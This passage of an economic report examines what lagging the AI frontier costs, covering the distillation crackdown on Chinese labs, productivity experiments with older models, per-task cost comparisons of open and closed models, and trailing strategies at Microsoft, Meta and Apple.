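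Even a cut of that size might leave enough tokens to be useful. A company that had been getting 100 billion, as MiniMax may have, would still get between 1 billion and 10 billion, and distilling R1 took only about 4 billion. But the models distilled from R1 learned mainly to solve problems with checkable answers. Copying a frontier agent's behaviour across many kinds of work probably takes far more tokens.

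*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported the first sign of damage on 26 November. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

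The same article reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. This forecast is about chips, not distillation, but the longer interval would still hurt Moonshot, because a model's lag grows until its successor arrives. If Moonshot's lag on release day stayed the same, doubling the interval to a year would add three months to its average lag.

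A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, threatens Moonshot's computing power. It requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

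The crackdown and the rule hit the same companies within a few weeks of each other, so either could explain a growing lag in early 2027. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, a company that loses computing power also gets less out of the data it has already collected. In a separate essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic credits both distillation and gaps in the export controls for keeping Chinese laboratories close.

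GLM-5.5 may also be late for ordinary reasons. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a first attempt at such a large model could easily run late. Z.ai missed at least part of its November target before the chip rule took effect, which is some evidence for the distillation explanation. But the claim about safeguards comes from one anonymous source.

The crackdown was also incomplete. Many Chinese developers turned to Google's newest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If they got most of what they needed from Gemini, a small effect of the crackdown on their models would show only that they could switch to distilling from a different model.

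Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence so far against the defences having had a large, immediate effect. Moonshot published the model's weights more than three months after Chhabra described mass account closures, yet on Raschka's measure it was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. But Moonshot could have collected the training data before the defences became effective, so a model that starts training in 2027 will be a better test.

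The two causes might eventually have distinguishable effects. A shortage of distilled data should most hurt the skills that the campaigns allegedly targeted, such as coding and tool use, while a shortage of chips should also lead to smaller base models and longer waits between releases. Companies that can train on domestic chips would suffer from the crackdown but much less from the rule, so comparing them with companies that rent overseas would help separate the two effects. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a December article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, treats limited compute and narrowing access to distillation as simultaneous problems and concludes that China needs a research system that can improve its models without outside help. If Chinese companies build one, even an accurate measurement of how much distillation helped them in 2026 may be of little use for predicting how far behind they will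 be later.

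## What does using an older model cost a firm or its workers?

A professional who works with a chatbot four months behind the frontier probably takes less than 3% longer to do a task. The loss can be much larger when an AI agent does the task alone, because the older model may not be able to finish it. Older models are usually cheaper, though, so many firms save money by using one for routine work.

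### Experiments with models of different ages

Most productivity experiments compare workers who have AI with workers who don't. A firm that lags has an older version of AI, so these experiments are weak evidence of what it loses by lagging. Two experiments by Ali Merali of Yale University are more relevant because professionals in them received models of different sizes and ages.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) hired 300 professional translators and gave each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three experienced translators graded the translations. Without AI, translators took about ten minutes per text. For every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

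These results are per tenfold increase in compute, not per year. Merali's second paper estimates that training compute grows about sixfold a year, so four months of lag would add about 3% to the time a translator needs. This leaves out progress from better algorithms. The effect also varies by worker. Translators who had been slow on a first test without AI gained more than four times as much from extra compute as the fast ones. With four months of lag, the slow group would need between 5% and 6% more time and the fast group about 1% more.

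The second experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), involved over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Here too, each participant got one of 13 models or none. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included evaluating vendor contracts, analysing test results and correcting a junior analyst's poor report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer, and double that if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

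Each year of model progress went with an 8% reduction in task time. The time saved by a model L months newer is therefore

1 − 0.92^(L/12)

For a four-month lag this is 2.7%, or about 43 seconds of a 26-minute task. For three months it is 2.1%.

The estimate is loose, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 5% for four months, based on the paper's standard error. Merali also included the workers without AI when calculating the slope, and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Part of the 8% may therefore come from having AI at all rather than from having a newer model. When Merali looked only at people with AI, a tenfold increase in compute went with 6% less time, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

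The loss appears larger when measured by participants' earnings per minute, including bonuses, which rose by 3.7 cents for each month of model progress. Four months would be worth about 15 cents per minute, or 8% of what the average AI user earned. But this slope has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because having any AI more than doubled earnings per minute.

An older model didn't seem to reduce the quality of people's work. On analysis and writing tasks, people with AI scored about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People improved the drafts of weak models, but their edits made the best models' drafts worse, which scored around 6 unedited.

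### Why the result may not hold for agents

When an agent works alone, no person lowers the quality of its output. Merali also had experts grade unedited answers, and the answers' scores rose by half a point out of 7 for every tenfold increase in training compute. If compute grows sixfold a year, a model four months behind would score about 0.13 points lower. That loss is small, but when people edited the answers, the loss was about zero.

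The experiment provides little evidence about today's agents, because participants had an ordinary chatbot with few tools, even for tasks such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. A year of model progress saved 4.8% of the time on such tasks, which is again indistinguishable from zero, and 10.7% on analysis and writing. The lower figure is weak evidence that newer models hardly help with agent work, because the difference nearly disappears when the calculation adjusts for participants' backgrounds, which makes the savings 9.6% and 10.5%.

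AI use has also changed since then. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. Menlo Ventures has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic.

### Tasks that only the newest model can finish

A firm loses nothing by using an older model for a task that the model does reliably. If only the newest model can do a task, the firm loses the whole benefit of automating it until it gets a model that can. For example, if automating a process would save $10,000 a month, a firm that waits three months for a capable model loses $30,000 in savings.

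A firm may not be ready to automate on the day the frontier model comes out. If it needs six months to redesign the process, and the cheaper model catches up within three, the lag costs it nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of slow adoption. It gives an ordinary firm much more protection than it gives a software start-up that can switch models in an afternoon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provides some evidence of a threshold. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the following week, according to Menlo Ventures. SemiAnalysis calls the model the start of the agentic era because it was so reliable, and found that an open model, Kimi K2.6, took 4.8 months to beat it on a set of agent benchmarks. A firm that could use only open models would have had to wait that long to do the same work.

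The range of affected tasks depends on how fast the frontier moves. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks closed models can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open models can. If a closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 could in early 2026, an open model 4.4 months behind would have the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours.

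A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so Mozilla's view that either model will do for tasks under eight hours is too generous. A simple way to estimate the difference between the models is to assume that the chance of finishing a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + t/H), where H is the model's horizon.

| Length of task | Leader (12-hour horizon) | Follower (7-hour horizon) |
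|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 64% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 47% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 37% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 15% |

On this curve, the older model does worse on tasks of every length, and the gap is widest for tasks of around eight to 12 hours. Horizons have grown since early 2026, so the gap is now probably widest for longer tasks.

On benchmarks of current agents, the loss from using an older model varies with the kind of work. Kimi K3 is a fair example of a model three months behind the frontier, since it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights. According to Mozilla, it scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, only half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierSWE, which tests models on real software-engineering tickets, K3 scored 81.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6%. A firm using K3 instead of Fable 5 would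 therefore complete about one fewer ticket out of every 19.

The gap in office work is harder to express as a share of tasks. Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, where graders compare models' professional work. If these points work as they do in chess, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The largest gap is in finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. The developers reported most of these scores themselves.

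The lag varies by type of work, so a firm should look at the lag for its own. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) calculated separate lags for 18 benchmarks. In June, open models were a month or two behind in coding but just under five months behind on average.

### How much cheaper are older models?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed study of prices. It uses daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when the platform carried just under 1% of the market. Weighted by use, open models scored 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They cost $0.23 per million tokens on average, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Yet closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue.

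Competition explains much of the price difference. Any company with enough computing power can sell access to an open model. 16 companies offered DeepSeek V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much users would have saved by switching from closed models to open ones that, in the same week, were cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA to 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and cost less than a tenth as much, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. Switching would have cut total spending by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how users chose among the better open models. Applying the middle estimate of 70.6% to a world market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion in 2025.

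This figure is very speculative because it assumes that OpenRouter's users are typical, that switching is free and that benchmark scores capture everything a user wants from a model. The last assumption is especially doubtful. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million of the $4.3 million that went to the ten largest developers on OpenRouter. The two most used Claude models were among those that Nagle and Yue thought users could replace. But many people used Claude as a coding agent, and none of the four benchmarks in the study tested that. Users could also have made some of the savings by switching to a newer and cheaper closed model instead of an open one.

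Open models have since become much more popular. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) both use data from Vercel, which routes requests from applications to models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives figures for customers of the data company Databricks, and *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) gives figures for OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures' figures for American firms are based on a survey of 400 managers who make AI spending decisions.

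| Where and when | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% | not given | Tunguz |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, 22 August 2026 | 62% | not given | Constellation Research |
| American firms, September 2026 | 19% | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 31% | not given | Blake |

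Many developers on the platforms compare models and switch often, so the survey is probably a better guide to ordinary firms. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) also found in August that open models were far from the norm in business, though many firms were testing them.

The price difference is smaller than it was in 2025 but still large. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) cites the Menlo report's average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. The best open models cost more than the open-model average. According to Mozilla, one of them was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, at 30% of Fable 5's list price.

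A firm that waits can also pay less for the same capability. Mozilla found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, equivalent to a steady fall of 24% every three months. But prices can also rise. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price.

### Why do closed models still get most of the money?

Open models' small share of spending is partly due to their lower price. Closed models cost more than five times as much per token, so open models would get only 16% of the money even if firms used them for half of their tokens. But American firms use closed models for 81% of their tokens, which the price difference doesn't explain.

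Closed models are better at hard tasks in ways that benchmarks miss. Interconnects argues that many of the most impressive improvements in the best closed models don't show up on public tests. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

Firms also seem willing to pay for quality. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a study of OpenRouter which found that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. As prices fell, many firms upgraded instead of buying the same intelligence for less. An economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that users with low-value tasks will move to open models while users with high-value tasks stay with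 premium ones. In July, Axios reported that companies were shifting towards cheaper Chinese models, which they could use for routine coding and customer service while saving expensive models for their hardest problems.

Switching costs probably matter too, especially in large firms. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes Nagle as saying that people build a whole ecosystem around a closed model, so moving to an open one is expensive at first. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, 23% complained that open models were hard to deploy and host, while 17% said they weren't good enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. But switching costs can't explain everything, because changing models on OpenRouter is easy and its users still chose closed models for four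 fifths of their tokens in 2025.

Trust is harder to test. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers mentioned security, privacy or compliance. Some of these worries are misplaced, since a firm can run an open model on its own servers without sending data to the developer. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that 89% of what American firms spend on open models goes to Chinese ones, so distrust of China hasn't stopped these firms. However, the figure doesn't cover firms that avoided open models because the best ones were Chinese.

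Habit looks like the weakest explanation, because buyers have switched models quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, but also that the leading models change often. According to Menlo Ventures, Google's share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. Open models' share on Databricks quadrupled in four months.

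Better performance on hard tasks is therefore probably the main reason, and switching costs are second. If so, most of the $24.8 billion was not really available to save.

### The cost of a completed task

Token prices leave out the cost of the people who check and correct a model's work, which is often much larger. If a person reviews every result and fixes the failures, the expected cost of a completed task is

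C = a + v + (1 − s)h

Here a is the price of the model's attempt, v is the cost of reviewing it, s is the model's success rate, and h is the cost of fixing a failure.

Suppose a firm uses Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 to work through software tickets. Each attempt at a ticket costs $5 with Fable 5 and $1.50 with K3. An engineer who costs $80 an hour reviews each result for 15 minutes ($20) and needs two hours to fix a failure ($160). These costs are assumptions, but each model's success rate is its score on FrontierSWE.

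| | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's attempt | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Review | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Fixing failures | 13.4% × $160 = $21.44 | 18.8% × $160 = $30.08 |
| Total | $46.44 | $51.58 |

K3 is 11% more expensive in total even though its attempts cost 70% less. The result depends mainly on how long a failure takes to fix. K3 saves $3.50 on each attempt but fails on an additional 5.4% of tickets, so the two models cost the same when h, the cost of fixing a failure, is $3.50 / 0.054, or about $65. That pays for 49 minutes of the engineer's time, and K3 is cheaper if failures take less time than that to fix. If K3 uses 50% more tokens than Fable 5, which is plausible because it tends to use many, the break-even point falls to 38 minutes.

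The older model is a better deal on routine work. If the success rates differed by only half a percentage point, as on Terminal-Bench, K3's extra failures would cost $0.80 per task and it would still save $2.70. The savings matter most when nobody checks each result, as when a model sorts a million customer emails, because tokens are then nearly the whole cost. But an error that a reviewer misses and that reaches a customer could cost far more than $160, which favours the better model.

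If an automatic test can detect when K3 has failed, a firm can also use both models and pass only the failed tickets to Fable 5. It pays $1.50 for every ticket and another $5 for the 18.8% that K3 fails, an average of $2.44. If Fable 5 fails only on tickets that K3 also fails, the engineer has no more to fix than with Fable 5 alone, and the total is $43.88 per ticket, which is cheaper than using either model alone. A firm that can't send its data to a closed model, perhaps for legal reasons, would pay $51.58, so the lag costs it $7.70 per ticket.

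## What does trailing cost the companies that build models?

A company that stays a few months behind can build its models more cheaply, but it usually earns much less from them. For a company that sells only models, the lost revenue seems to outweigh the savings. Trailing costs companies like Microsoft and Apple less because they have other businesses and can buy access to a better model.

### What a follower saves

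Leading developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, not on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only a tenth of it on final training runs. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. A follower that already knew which ideas worked could in principle avoid much of this spending.

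Denain and Wu checked whether followers skip it, using figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026. The table's last column follows from their estimates.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
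| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If all three companies needed a final run of the same size, Z.ai's total bill would be 78% of OpenAI's and MiniMax's would be 42%. MiniMax's low figure may have little to do with imitation. Its video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of its training spending, and without its video models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide margins of error for each.

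The classic study of older industries found savings of a similar size. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner looked at 48 new products, mostly from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. But in about half the cases the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%, and in one in seven the imitator saved nothing. These costs included building the factory, which an imitator has to pay for just as the inventor did, and compute is a similar expense in AI.

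Waiting saves money in a second way, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls tenfold a year, which is near the middle of the published estimates, the same final training run costs 44% less after three months and 68% less after six. If it falls only threefold, the savings are 24% and 42%. But the leader will be using the same improvements to build a better model, so the follower's cheaper model will no longer be the best.

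### How much more do the leaders earn?

Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. The figure comes from the company's amended prospectus, summarised in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It is unaudited, but it is ordinary revenue for those three months.

Most other figures in the industry are run rates, which scale up a recent period, often a month, to a full year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that no accounting standard defines run rate and that some companies annualise bookings instead of revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion on 31 October.

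OpenAI started 2026 ahead, with a self-reported run rate of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. By June, Anthropic seemed to have gained an advantage over OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

Companies that trail the frontier have much less revenue than the leaders. Mistral told the Financial Times in February 2026 that its run rate had passed $400 million, when Anthropic's was 35 times as large. In their prospectuses, MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai reported 191 million yuan, about $27 million, for the first half. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The Chinese figures are more than a year old and predate those companies' best models, so Anthropic's revenue may be a smaller multiple of theirs now.

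Customer spending gives a rough idea of Moonshot's position. Open models received only 4% of American firms' spending on models in September 2026, by Menlo Ventures' figures, so all Chinese open models had less than 4% of that market. Their developers didn't collect all of that, because a firm that runs an open model through a hosting company may pay the model's developer nothing. One such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

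MiniMax and Z.ai spent less on research compute than OpenAI, but more relative to their revenue. MiniMax spent about twice its revenue and Z.ai more than three times. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 1.4 times its revenue, which press reports put at $3.7 billion. This suggests that imitation hadn't saved the two followers enough to make up for their low sales. It doesn't prove that following is a bad business, because young companies often spend far more than they earn.

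A short delay is also expensive when sales are growing fast. If a company's revenue grows by a fraction g each quarter, a three-month delay costs it g / (1 + g) of its current quarterly revenue. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter, so a three-month delay would have cost it 32% of that quarter's revenue, or $5.4 billion. In a mature market growing at 5% a quarter, the loss would be less than 5%.

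This calculation assumes that the same number of customers would have arrived three months later. The true loss could be smaller, because wider interest in AI would have produced some of the growth anyway, or larger, because some customers would have signed up with a rival and stayed.

### Is the premium for being first or for being better?

These figures alone can't show that customers pay for the newest capability, because the leaders also have better-known brands and more finished products. Some episodes help separate the effect of capability from the effects of brand and product.

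SemiAnalysis compared models from late 2025 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on its set of agent benchmarks. Users still had a better experience with Opus, which Anthropic had developed together with Claude Code, the program that lets the model work on a programmer's files. After OpenAI's o1 began the era of reasoning models, OpenAI and Google took turns at the top of the leaderboards. Anthropic didn't compete for first place during this period, but it made Claude the default coding agent. Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025.

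A model can be close to the frontier on benchmarks but far behind in sales. DeepSeek's R1 came within four months of o1-preview on several benchmarks and caused a crash in technology shares, but SemiAnalysis says, with some exaggeration, that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

Some evidence suggests that quality relative to rivals matters from month to month. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a difficult period for Anthropic's models, when users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's terms for retaining customers' data made its strongest model, Fable, less attractive. The data terms were a problem of trust, which a more capable model wouldn't have fixed.

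Mowshowitz also mentions that demand may be seasonal, and growth of 144% in a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway. The run rate rose by $10 billion (14%) in October, compared with about 10% a month between May and September. This fits Mowshowitz's view that growth was picking up again, but one month is weak evidence.

Having the best model probably earns a company a premium, but customers seem to judge "best" by how well the whole product does their work. A few weeks' lead in releasing a capability is worth much less if the product around it is poor.

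### Microsoft's "off-frontier" strategy

In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defended trailing the frontier on purpose. He told CNBC that building the best model first was very expensive and an unnecessary duplication. It was cheaper, he said, to wait "three or six months" for the frontier to go first, and Microsoft could then concentrate on particular uses. He called this approach "off-frontier" and described the aim as playing "a very tight second" (CNBC interview, reproduced in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*).

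Microsoft could accept this because it didn't have to sell second-best models. It had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and could put OpenAI's newest models into its own products. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant had a similar feature within weeks.

The strategy was also only partly a choice. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could do. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, once those limits were gone. In the April interview, Suleyman had already called long-term self-sufficiency in AI "mission-critical" for Microsoft.

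In June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. According to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026), it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old, on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. On that one benchmark, which Microsoft chose, the company was as far behind as Suleyman had said it should be. But Suleyman now talked about catching up, and told Semafor that Microsoft had the resources to do it and would do so without distilling other companies' models.

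Microsoft then began to replace its suppliers, moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own in July (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that the company's own model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a lower cost.

In October, Suleyman told employees that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) adds that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models. A base model needs much more training before it is a product. A follower should also expect roughly this saving. If the required compute falls tenfold a year, it falls fourfold in about seven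 months, and OpenAI must have trained its base model some time before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that investors barely reacted.

By November, Microsoft was marketing models as slightly worse than the best but much cheaper. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises MAI Code 2 as only 2% worse at coding than GPT-6.1 Sol for about two fifths of the price, and 4% worse than Claude Opus 5.5 for a twentieth of the price. These are the seller's own figures, and a model that scores 96% as well on a benchmark may fail at the tasks customers pay most for.

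Microsoft's largest known loss came from offering a product that people liked less than its rivals' products, not from lagging in models. It launched Copilot early, ran it on OpenAI's best models and could distribute it through Windows, Office and GitHub. Even with these advantages, consumers preferred ChatGPT, and programmers preferred Claude and the coding tool Cursor. A UBS analyst doubted that Copilot had enough users to satisfy Wall Street.

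### Meta paid to catch up and Apple paid for access

Meta had more to lose from a weak model because it had made its own models central to its plans. Arbel and Tokson note that after R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods. Its next models, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed developers. SemiAnalysis says Llama 4 Maverick ended the enthusiasm for open models that R1 had started.

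Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. It released the closed Muse Wonder models 18 months after Llama 4.

Only part of this spending is a cost of trailing, because Meta still owns its share of Scale AI and would have spent heavily on AI anyway. But it had to rebuild its research organisation in a hurry, when the people it wanted were most expensive.

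Apple turned to a competitor instead. It announced a more personal version of Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Meta's investment in Scale AI would pay for about 14 years of access at that price.

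Apple could buy a rival's model because people buy iPhones for many other reasons, and iPhone sales reached a record in the last quarter of 2025 without the new Siri. A company whose only product is a model can't do that and stay in the same business. The agreement also leaves Apple dependent on Google, which makes a competing phone system and could raise the price when the agreement ends.

A company that has bought too many chips for its own models can also rent them out. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. This limits the cost of falling behind, since chips keep much of their value even if the models trained on them don't sell.

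### When do early leads last?

The first company in a market often doesn't keep its lead. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 product categories in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). They used reports written at the time, because surveys of surviving firms leave out failed pioneers and often record the current leader as the first entrant. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and pioneers' average market share was 10%. Companies that led during a market's early growth did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

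AI has followed this pattern, but faster. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. Cognition demonstrated its coding agent Devin in March 2024, but Anthropic was the first to combine a strong model and a good program into a product that sold widely. However, Golder and Tellis studied whole product categories over decades, so their results are weak evidence about whether it pays to release the next version of an existing product three months earlier.

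Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) explains when an early lead should last. A pioneer can keep its lead through better technology that rivals can't copy, by securing scarce resources first, or because customers find it difficult or expensive to switch. Followers can copy the pioneer's work, wait until it is clear what customers want, and take advantage of new technology that the pioneer is slow to adopt. Later work on software markets gives more weight to network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

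**Network effects** are weak for AI models. A Claude user gains almost nothing directly when a stranger uses it too. Arbel and Tokson therefore doubt that a first mover could keep the market the way a social network can, and note that the leading developers change places in the rankings every month. Add-on tools that work with only one company's agent could create a mild network effect, but programmers can adapt many of them to another model.

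**Switching costs** are stronger, especially in large firms. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching costs don't fade in the same way. It cites how deeply firms have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. Anthropic's own figures, reported by Rijo, are consistent with this. The customers it had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. But they may have stayed because they liked the product, not because leaving was hard. American firms also moved a lot of their spending from Google to Anthropic within a year, so they can switch when they have a good reason.

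Compute is scarce, and companies that reserve chips years ahead pay much less than those that need them at once. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Those purchases and $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme were the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic was a leader in models but still bought compute late, so leading in models doesn't guarantee a lead in securing compute.

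**Learning from users** could help companies with more customers build better models. Microsoft cut off some employees' access to Claude Code, partly to save money and partly so that their use of GitHub Copilot would help improve it. Learning from users could become the most durable of the five advantages, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much it improves a model.

Better technology clearly gives a company an advantage, but a short one. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models needed to match the first closed model of each era has halved twice, to about five or six months in the latest era. Leaders have responded by releasing models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. Epoch AI concludes that a company can't keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, so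 it has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' systems.

### Will open-weight models drive prices down to cost?

Competition between the hosts of an open-weight model pushes its price towards the cost of running it. If the open model is as good as a closed one, the closed model's developer has to cut its price too and can no longer recover the cost of research. SemiAnalysis calls this outcome disastrous for the leading laboratories' margins.

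The argument depends on the models being close substitutes. Suppose again that a person reviews every result and fixes the failures. The most that a leader can charge for an attempt at a task is

P_leader = P_follower + (s_leader − s_follower) × h

where P is the price of an attempt, s is a model's success rate and h is the cost of fixing a failure. In the earlier example of software tickets, an attempt with Kimi K3 cost $1.50, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 5.4 percentage points more of the tickets, and each failure cost $160 to fix. Anthropic could charge up to $10.14 per attempt, almost seven times K3's price, before the firm would do better with K3. If the difference in success were only half a percentage point, the limit would be $2.30.

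Open models can eliminate the premium that leaders charge for routine work while barely reducing it for hard work. To keep its prices high, a leader needs a steady supply of tasks where its model is noticeably better and mistakes are expensive. A follower can hurt the leader without fully catching up, because the leader can't charge much for a task once it becomes routine.

Price pressure would probably continue even if some current followers went bankrupt. Interconnects argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one on a large scale, so if one country banned powerful open models, someone elsewhere would train and release them. Low prices also hurt the developers of open models, probably sooner than they hurt the leaders, because these developers compete with hosts that never paid for the training.

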